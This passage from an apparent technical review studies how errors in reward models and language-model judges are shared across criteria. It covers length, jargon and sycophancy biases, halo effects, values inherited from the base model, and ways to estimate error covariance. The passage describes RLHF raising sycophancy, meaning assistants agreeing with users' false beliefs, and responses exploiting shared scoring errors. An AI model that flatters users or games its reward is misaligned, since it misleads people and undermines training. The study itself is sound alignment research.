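Outputs that share a network may not share an error, because one of them may have zero weight on the source of the error. The similarity of two outputs' weights depends partly on their labels. Zhang and colleagues train their attribute outputs on HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness are very highly correlated. Two outputs trained to predict nearly the same labels from the same numbers will probably have similar weights, and so similar errors. The verbosity output could have very different weights, since its labels have almost no correlation with those for helpfulness.

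Zhang and colleagues also prove that a response with an overall score of r has an average attribute score of at least cr − ε, where c and ε are constants. Their main assumption is that responses that win comparisons also tend to have higher attribute labels. They see this link between overall and attribute scores as an advantage, because comparisons are plentiful and attribute labels are scarce. However, the link could also pass on a mistake, because if the reward model overrates confident answers overall, the minimum for their average attribute score rises too. The theorem relates scores rather than errors, so it does not give a value for rho.

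They argue that attribute scores make the reward model harder to exploit, because a response has to do well on every attribute. This argument is weaker if the scores share an error, since a response that exploits it may raise several scores at once. In their experiments, the overall score from the jointly trained network worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the two kinds of score may contain much of the same information. They evaluated the results with another reward model, which could have had some of the same faults.

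### Surface features that stand in for quality

A network can detect a bulleted list more easily than a false statement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests five features that might stand in for quality: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the effect of other changes introduced by rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer counted as better.

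The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average. The rate was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness, and about 15 per cent for lists. It was about 41 per cent for sycophancy, but those disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the reward models chose the sycophantic answer only slightly less often than people did. They chose jargon and vagueness much more often than people did. If one source caused all these errors, its loadings would have to be large for jargon and vagueness and close to zero for lists and sycophancy.

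All four reward models were trained on the same data, so the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two responses used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent when only one used jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. This contrast is the study's main evidence that reward models amplify patterns in their training data.

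Part of this apparent amplification could come from counting choices instead of measuring scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4 per cent chance of being chosen corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that learnt that lead would always score the jargon-filled answer higher than an otherwise equal one. Regret depends on the size of the error in points, so a high rate of biased choices can produce little regret. Counting choices would not explain a preference for a feature that people chose less often in the training data.

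The researchers varied one feature at a time, so the study shows that several biases exist in the same reward models, but not whether they share a cause. A tendency to reward anything that sounds expert could explain the biases toward both jargon and vagueness, but so could two unrelated patterns in the data.

### Five biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. In the length test, they had a language model expand correct answers to school maths problems from about 170 words to about 480. In another, they began correct answers with an admission of doubt. They then measured how often each reward model still scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. To test sycophancy, they had the user suggest wrong answers to questions that the reward model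 could otherwise get right.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is longer | Change in accuracy when the correct answer expresses doubt | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | −9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 points | −30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 points | −23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 points | −22.6 points | 58.3% |
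| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 points | −27.1 points | 30.8% |

The four newer models penalise length. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the older bias towards long answers. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which include earlier Skywork models, scored the longer answer higher 60.1 per cent of the time. The two studies used different kinds of questions, but the contrast suggests that a loading can change sign from one version of a reward model to the next.

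Accuracy also varied with the position of the correct answer in a list of options. Its standard deviation across four positions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to nearly 28, depending on the reward model and the benchmark.

The fifth bias was towards the style of particular language models. For ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under each one than under the others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks. But all five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

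The five reward models could serve as five draws of a shared source, but five is too few to estimate rho. In the table, the changes for length and doubt have a correlation of 0.80 across all five models but −0.64 without DeBERTa. Three of the models also come from the same training pipeline, so the draws are not independent.

To find out which biases had a simple linear form, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal numbers over responses with a feature and over responses without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which they removed from the internal numbers before calculating the score. This brought the penalty for expressing doubt to within 4 points of zero in every model. It also reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty for length from 25 points to about 6, and position bias in some models. These three biases are therefore roughly linear, unlike sycophancy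 and the preference for particular styles, which were not reliably corrected by removing one direction.

The study comes closest to showing that one cause can affect several behaviours when it tries to remove sycophancy. On one benchmark, this reduced the rate at which Skywork-Llama-8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 30.5 to 17.7 per cent, but also reduced its acceptance of useful correct suggestions from 35.9 to 16.0 per cent. One internal direction therefore affected two behaviours, although both involve agreement with the user. The other results show several biases in one model but don't establish whether these share a cause. Researchers could test this by removing the direction for length and checking whether the penalty for doubt changes.

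### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", ranked against words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

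Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For a question about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if they reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

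The ten models also had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They built one reward model on Llama and another on Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds. It took about 100,000 comparisons to largely close the gap, and even then reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. The original Llama and Gemma models already had the same difference in their word probabilities before reward model training.

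If two reward models learn from identical labels but still differ, the labels can't be the cause of the difference. At most one of the models can match the values a developer wants, so the choice of base model must cause an error in at least one of them.

This experiment is stronger evidence of breadth than the studies of surface features, because it changes one cause and finds an effect on two values. But when some words rise in rank, others must fall, so some of the opposite movement in agency and communion may be automatic. The answers are also single words, and the same leanings may affect the score of a full response less.

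Opposite errors such as these do harm when two values compete for a fixed budget. Suppose a short answer about whether to take a job abroad must divide a fixed amount of space between independence and relationships. If the reward model overvalues one by 0.1 and undervalues the other by 0.1, and each has a curvature of 1, the loss is 0.01.

Christian and colleagues found differences on five more values in the ten existing models. On a question about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The base model looks like a single cause that affects many components, but they did not run the controlled experiment for these values. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on a question about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, models with the same base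 ranked the words higher on both questions, so the difference may reflect how the models score the words themselves rather than the values the words describe.

### How training spreads an error across behaviours

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse when training on a reward model's scores makes an assistant more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They find that training increases agreement if the covariance between agreement and exp(score/t) across the starting model's responses is positive, and reduces it if the covariance is negative. Here t is the strength of the KL penalty.

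When the penalty is strong, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

Cov(agreement, score)/t

For a single prompt, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses, where p is the starting model's rate of agreement. Suppose half of its responses agree, agreeing responses score 0.2 points higher on average, and t is 0.5. The covariance is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. If the starting model agreed only 2 per cent of the time, the same gap would raise agreement by less than one percentage point, because training would have few agreeing responses to reinforce.

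Average scores can be misleading when the penalty is weak. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 5, for an average of 0.5. Training reduces agreement if t is 10 but increases it if t is 1, because the exponential then gives much more weight to the rare scores of 5.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores to the annotators, assuming that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent people's preferences exactly. Under these assumptions and the Bradley–Terry model, the gap has the same sign as the annotators' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. The gap can therefore be negative even when annotators choose the agreeing response in most comparisons. For example, if they choose it 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1 per cent of the time in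 the tenth, they choose it in 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is −0.09.

They also conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because annotators may reward agreement with their own mistakes. The French comparison website compar:IA has users vote on responses to their own prompts.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had an assistant write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement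 had the higher average score and decreased on the others.

Their experiments cover one behaviour, but the theorem applies to any measurable behaviour. An error in the score adds about Cov(behaviour, error)/t to the change in each behaviour. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points too many to confident answers, half of the starting model's answers are confident, and t is 0.5. Suppose also that confident answers leave out sources 30 per cent of the time and caveats 50 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 20 per cent for other answers. Training then raises the overall rate of missing sources from 20 to about 22 per cent, and of missing caveats from 35 to about 38 per cent, even though the reward model has no separate error about sources or caveats.

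The formula shows how one error could affect many components, but the experiments confirm only the direction of its effect on sycophancy. An auditor could test the wider prediction by measuring many behaviours before and after training.

### Errors that do no harm

A reward model with five biases can train a better assistant than one with two. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses policy gradient training, the usual method in RLHF, which repeatedly makes small changes that raise the average score. In the paper's simplest case, the push towards a response is its current probability multiplied by its score minus the current average. A wrong score is therefore usually harmless if it is below the starting average, because training moves the assistant away from that response anyway. A wrong score also has little effect if the assistant almost never gives the response.

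Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so training pushes the assistant towards the mediocre response about 26 times as strongly as towards the best one. In simulations with these rewards, the assistant became stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. When Shang and colleagues introduced an error by scoring that response −1, the assistant moved straight to the best one. They prove that without this error, the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

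A similar problem can arise when an objective rewards each component separately. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one if it got half credit for each, but could learn both if it got credit only for following both.

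The proofs cover simplified models with a single prompt and exact calculations of each training step. Their result for rare responses is consistent with the earlier example, in which a one-in-a-million response with a score 20 points too high caused a large regret. That example described the best possible model for the faulty score, while the proof covers a limited period of training and scores between −1 and 1. The longer training continues, the rarer a response has to be for the guarantee to hold.

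Shang and colleagues also tested whether their categories help predict real training results. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The standard measure of a reward model is how often it scores the preferred response highest. Their adjusted version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the assistant's average. It usually predicted the improvement from training better than the standard measure did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A count of biases can't serve as an estimate of loss when a measure designed to ignore harmless errors predicts so little.

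## Measuring how much of the error is shared

No one can calculate a correlation from a finished objective's single error vector, because a correlation describes how two quantities vary together and each error has only one value. If the targets for examples and caveats are both 20 words too long, a preference for longer text may have caused both errors, or two unrelated mistakes may happen to match.

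A developer can address this in two ways. The first is a repeat study, in which the developer specifies the objective several times with different sources and looks at which errors tend to occur together. This can provide an estimate of rho, but it misses any bias that all the sources share. The second is a reference check, in which the developer compares one specification with a trusted standard to see whether its errors are mostly in one direction. This can reveal a bias that the repeat study misses, but it doesn't show whether a new source would have the same bias.

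### Repeat studies

In a full repeat study, several annotator pools each answer in several elicitation formats, and the developer trains several types of reward model on each set of answers. Four pools, three formats and three types of reward model produce 36 specifications. The developer then measures every component in each specification, for example by changing only the length of a response and recording how much its score changes.

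Educational researchers analyse such data with generalizability theory. This method splits measurement error among raters, test items, occasions and other sources (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). For an objective, it would give separate variances for pools, formats and reward models. If each source shifts all components by the same amount, the covariance between two components' errors is the sum of those three variances, and rho is that sum divided by the variance of one error.

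In the earlier example of a document with 100 parts, the shared variance was 0.0005 and the expected loss was 2.98 points. Suppose 0.0003 of that variance comes from annotator pools, 0.0001 from formats and 0.0001 from reward models. Annotator pools then cause 1.5 points of the loss, formats and reward models cause 0.5 each, and independent errors cause the remaining 0.48. The developer should therefore look at the annotators first.

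Real sources don't move all components equally. A pool that lengthens half the parts and shortens the other half by the same amount causes no overall shift, so its whole effect appears in the interaction between pool and component. Measuring only the overall shift is acceptable if the loss depends only on the total, because the effects cancel there too. For other loss matrices, the developer needs the full covariance matrix.

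*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) provides an example of such an analysis. Its design combined every person with every model, prompt template and format, and with a fifth factor, which makes 31 effects. Each combination had only one observation, so the researchers could not separate the five-way interaction from random noise. Variance estimates can come out negative by chance. The researchers kept negative estimates when calculating the other variances and set them to zero only when reporting the results.

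Repeating each combination solves the problem with noise, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs. It also points out that the error from a judge's particular treatment of a particular system can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding test items. Similarly, a developer with few annotator pools can't make up for it by asking each pool more questions.

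*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) comes close to separating the error that an objective's components share from the error specific to each one. It divides the signed error in language models' ratings among the model, the prompt, the item and the observation. Differences between models had an estimated variance of 0.09 when they applied to every item and 0.06 when they were specific to particular items. If items are like components, much of the error from the choice of model is shared. But the interval around the 0.09 estimate runs from 0.03 to 0.24, so the shared variance could be anywhere from half to four times the item-specific estimate.

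### Reference checks

A reference check needs correct answers, which researchers can sometimes get by constructing the responses to be judged. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 constructed short answers, with a checklist of ten elements for each question. The researchers decided in advance which elements each answer would contain, so they know its true total. The paper defines a judge's leniency as its average total minus the true total. This difference is the sum of the judge's errors over the ten elements. Constructed answers may, however, differ from the responses that a trained model produces.

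A language model is a riskier reference. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A developer who checks a reward model against another model with the same base could therefore miss the errors that the base caused.

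Suppose a developer has good references for 50 of a document's 1,000 parts. The targets for those parts are 3 words too long on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 words. The standard error of the average is 10/√50, or 1.4 words, so the targets probably share a bias towards length. An average error of 3 words adds up to 3,000 words over 1,000 parts. If the loss is half the square of the total error, measured in hundreds of words, this gives a loss of 450 points. About 100 of those points come from the uncertainty in the average, so a better estimate is 350.

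The developer has to choose the direction before looking at the errors. Any error vector points in its own direction, so someone who searches for a pattern afterwards will always find one. The overall total is a natural choice when the loss depends on it. Another is a set of loadings predicted by a hypothesis, such as positive loadings wherever a confident tone could pass for quality.

### From judgements to an expected loss

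The following example is invented. Three annotator pools each set target lengths for four parts of a document, and the developer has found the best lengths by testing many versions on readers. Subtracting these reference lengths from the pools' targets gives the residuals, in words:

| Pool | Definitions | Examples | Caveats | Summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +35 | +45 | −15 | +30 | +95 |
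| B | 0 | +30 | +10 | +10 | +50 |
| C | −5 | −15 | +5 | −10 | −25 |
| Average | +10 | +20 | 0 | +10 | +40 |

Some of this variation is sampling noise. If 100 annotators set each target and their individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 words, each figure has a noise variance of 2,500/100, or 25. A different group of annotators sets each target, so the noise affects the variances but not the covariances, and the developer subtracts 25 from each variance.

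If the same annotators had set all four targets, the noise in those targets would be correlated too. The developer could then split each pool in half at random and calculate the covariance between each pair of parts, using one half's error for the first part and the other half's error for the second. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance.

To estimate the covariance matrix, the developer subtracts each part's average, multiplies the deviations for each pair of parts, adds the products over the three pools and divides by two, which is the number of pools minus one. After the correction for noise, the result is:

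| | Definitions | Examples | Caveats | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 450 | 525 | −275 | 400 |
| Examples | 525 | 950 | −225 | 600 |
| Caveats | −275 | −225 | 150 | −200 |
| Summary | 400 | 600 | −200 | 375 |

The largest shared factor is the direction in which the errors vary most, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Here it accounts for 92 per cent of the variance, with loadings of about 20, 30, −10 and 20 words. A pool that prefers longer definitions, examples and summaries therefore tends to prefer shorter caveats.

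The last step is the loss formula. If readers care only about total length, the variance part of the expected loss is half the sum of the table's entries. The formula also needs the average bias. The average total is 40 words too long, but an average of only three pools still contains a third of the variance between them, which the developer has to subtract from its square. With lengths in hundreds of words:

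| Contribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Variances | 0.096 |
| Cross-terms | 0.083 |
| Average bias | 0.019 |
| Total | 0.198 |

The developer could get the same total by averaging the loss over the three pools and subtracting the noise. The longer calculation is useful because it separates out the shared loss, which grows quadratically with the number of parts. A document with forty parts, ten like each of these four, all moved by the same source in the same way, would have a shared loss of about 18 points instead of 0.18.

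Three pools are too few to support that prediction. Before the correction for noise, the largest factor accounts for 89 per cent of the variance, but even if the four errors were independent with equal variances, three pools would produce a share at least that large about a quarter of the time. The table also implies a correlation of −1.06 between definitions and caveats, which is impossible. A developer can pull estimates this noisy towards a simpler pattern, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* does for its judges using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

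### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Correlating an existing dataset's scores on different criteria would not measure shared error, although it would be much easier. Good responses tend to be good in several ways. A careful writer checks the facts and also organises the answer well, so even perfect raters would give correlated scores for accuracy and organisation.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) report such correlations in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. Former management consultants scored 210 reports by AI research agents on five criteria. The correlation between criteria averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.45 between data integrity and format to 0.74 between data integrity and precise execution. Asthana and colleagues suggest that the rubric measures two or three underlying factors instead of five.

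A single expert scored each report, so a halo effect could have produced some of the correlation, and the data can't separate this from the effect of real quality. Real quality probably produced much of the correlation, because a report's average score correlated at 0.80 with the share of automatic checks it passed.

Raw correlations can also hide a shared error. Suppose the true scores for brevity and thoroughness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.25, and a general impression adds the same error, with a variance of 0.25, to both. The covariance between the observed scores is then −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, so the scores are uncorrelated even though their errors are perfectly correlated.

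Psychologists have the same problem with ratings of people. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) give five reasons why ratings of two traits may be correlated. The traits may have a common cause, one may affect the other, or the words for them may overlap in meaning. The rater may also like or dislike the person, or tend to give everyone high scores. Only the last two correspond to shared errors in an objective.

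Taking the two ratings from different people isolates some of these errors. Leising and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 samples in which ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when the same acquaintance gave both, but at 0.04 when two acquaintances gave one each. Most of the correlation in that data therefore came from the individual raters. But this method doesn't detect a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for neat formatting.

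### Residual halo in twelve model judges

A better measure subtracts an estimate of the correct score from each rating and correlates what remains. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for 12 language models from four providers, each of which scored 2,377 student essays three times. Of these essays, 977 were practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, scored on five competencies, and 1,400 were in English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

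The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts a score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. When a judge scores an essay above the prediction on several competencies at once, the residuals are correlated, and their average correlation is the residual halo. The residual halo averaged 0.264 for the Brazilian essays and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges. Raw correlations between the competencies were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli does not treat them as evidence of halo.

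Residual halo describes how one judge's errors move together from essay to essay, whereas rho describes how errors move together from source to source. If a smooth style raised every judge's scores for grammar and argument by the same amount, there would be halo within each judge but no variation between judges.

Halo can still cause a loss directly, because regret under a KL penalty grows with the variance of the score error across responses. If a developer trains on the sum of five scores whose errors have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.264, that variance is about 2.1 times as large as it would be with independent errors (1 + 4 × 0.264). With 50 such scores, it would be about 14 times as large. These figures assume that the halo in essay scores carries over to an assistant's responses, which no one has shown.

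The comparison with people is less clear. The pre-registered analysis used trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. However, the judges and the human raters scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

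Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the people and analysed all the scores together:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because this check was not pre-registered and came after the first result was known.

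The human figures also rose sharply even though the ratings were the same, probably because the analysis estimates an essay's quality from all the scores it includes. When 11 judges and two people score an essay, the estimate mostly reflects the judges. A person who noticed a real strength that the judges missed would appear to have halo. For the same reason, the method would count an impression that all raters share as part of the essay's quality.

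Sunkavalli also tested a possible remedy by having six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 Brazilian essays with a separate call for each competency instead of one call for all five. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. In the example of training on the sum of five scores, this would reduce the multiplier from 2.2 to 1.6. Ito and Kashima's result for crowd workers is consistent with this. The test was small and exploratory, and it used only essays.

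### CorrGap

*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, August 2026) proposes CorrGap, a measure that tests whether a judge's score on one criterion depends on the text's quality on others. CorrGap requires human scores on every criterion.

To calculate CorrGap for relevance, for example, a researcher groups the summaries by their human relevance score and splits each group in half. The first half contains the summaries whose other human scores are closest to their relevance score, in percentiles, and the second half contains the rest. The researcher then correlates the judge's scores with the human scores across all the first halves, and separately across all the second halves. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations. A judge that confuses relevance with fluency will make small errors when both are good or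 both are bad, but larger errors when they differ.

Li and Chaturvedi validated the measure in two ways. They first applied it to FactScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and checks each against the source document, so fluency should hardly affect it. On a scale where a correlation of 1 is 100 points, FactScore had gaps of 5.0 to 5.9 points with three language models, and none was statistically significant. A general-purpose judge had significant gaps of 12.0 to 22.4 points. They also tested the measure without controlling for the human score when splitting the texts, and this version wrongly flagged FactScore with two of the three models.

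They also created artificial scores by adding errors to human ones. Some of the errors were random, while others pushed a score towards the text's quality on the other criteria. The table shows the average p-value, which should be small when the scores depend on other criteria:

| Share of scores with dependent errors | Average p-value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 |
| 33% | 0.047 |
| 67% | 0.013 |
| 100% | 0.001 |

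CorrGap therefore responds to the kind of error it is meant to detect. It was less sensitive on the smallest of the four datasets, where the average p-value was still 0.146 when a third of the scores were affected. It may also raise too many false alarms, since a well-calibrated test's p-values average about 0.5 when there is no dependence.

Across ten language models and three ways of using them as judges, every combination had a significant gap on at least some criteria. The average gap ranged from 11.9 to 21.7 points. Larger models usually agreed more closely with people but did not consistently have smaller gaps, so accuracy and independence need separate tests.

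The human scores could also have halo. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both halves. They argue that halo would have affected annotators to different degrees and so reduced their agreement where the criteria differed. That argument does not rule out halo that affects all annotators equally.

Their results also make separate scoring look less promising. Their judges wrote out some reasoning before each score, and the researchers compared scoring one criterion at a time with scoring all of them together:

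| Model | Average gap, separate | Average gap, together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 20.5 |

Separate scoring clearly helped with only one of the three models. The two studies are hard to compare, because Sunkavalli's judges gave scores without reasoning, and Li and Chaturvedi told their judges to keep the criteria independent when scoring them together. A developer should test separate scoring on the judge and criteria they plan to use before relying on it.

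CorrGap also can't replace an estimate of the error covariance in the loss formula, because it is an unsigned difference between two correlations. It can still identify criteria that need a closer look.

### Small correlations and many components

An objective with many components needs a very precise estimate of rho. The multiplier compared with independent errors, 1 + (d − 1) rho, hardly changes for 20 components over a range of rho that makes a large difference for 1,000:

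| rho | Multiplier with 20 components | Multiplier with 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51 |

Suppose a repeat study has n pools and measures d components. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variances and rho is close to zero, the standard error of the average correlation is about √(2/(d(d − 1)(n − 1))). This gives:

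| Pools | Standard error with 20 components | Standard error with 200 components |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

A study with 30 pools and 20 components could thus estimate rho as zero when its true value was 0.027, two standard errors away. For an objective with 1,000 components, the loss would then be 28 times as large as the developer expected. Measuring 200 components instead of 20 would reduce that factor to 3.6. The components in the study should be a random sample of those in the objective, since an average over the 20 easiest to measure may not hold for the rest.

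Measuring more components helps only up to a point. Even if a developer measured all 1,000 in every pool, the variance of the total error would still rest on one total per pool. For normally distributed errors, the true variance could lie anywhere in these ranges, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Pools | True variance as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
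| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 |

Estimating this part of the loss to within a factor of about two therefore takes 20 to 30 pools. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes the same limit for benchmarks, where some parts of the variance have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom but the variance between systems has only the number of systems minus one. A developer who wants separate variances for formats and for reward models would likewise need 20 to 30 of each.

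### What a few sources cannot reveal

A study with n pools can find at most n − 1 shared factors, however many components it measures. It can also miss a rare factor. If one pool in twenty has a supervisor who insists on long answers, a random sample of ten pools will include none of them 60 per cent of the time.

The sources also need to differ in what causes their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and finds that their errors are correlated. Both may read rubrics too literally, follow the same unstated conventions, share assumptions from training or avoid giving top marks. Disagreement among the human raters could also explain some of the correlation, and the data can't separate these causes. A developer who replaced one kind of judge with the other might therefore keep the same cause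 of error while believing the source had changed.

An error that every source shares is the hardest to find, because a repeat study measures only how the sources differ. When Kohli's panel of nine judges made unanimous mistakes, about half were wrongly saying that one sentence contradicted another, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5 per cent of all items. This shared tendency is visible only because the dataset has correct answers, since from the verdicts alone these items would have looked the most certain.

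A developer can find an error common to all annotator pools by combining a repeat study with a reference check. In an earlier example, every pool made each part 2 words too long. Comparing one pool with a reference would not be enough to find this bias, because the shared source typically moves a single pool's targets by 2.2 words even without it. Averaging the targets of 20 pools and comparing them with a sound reference on 400 parts would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 words, small enough to detect a bias of 2 words.
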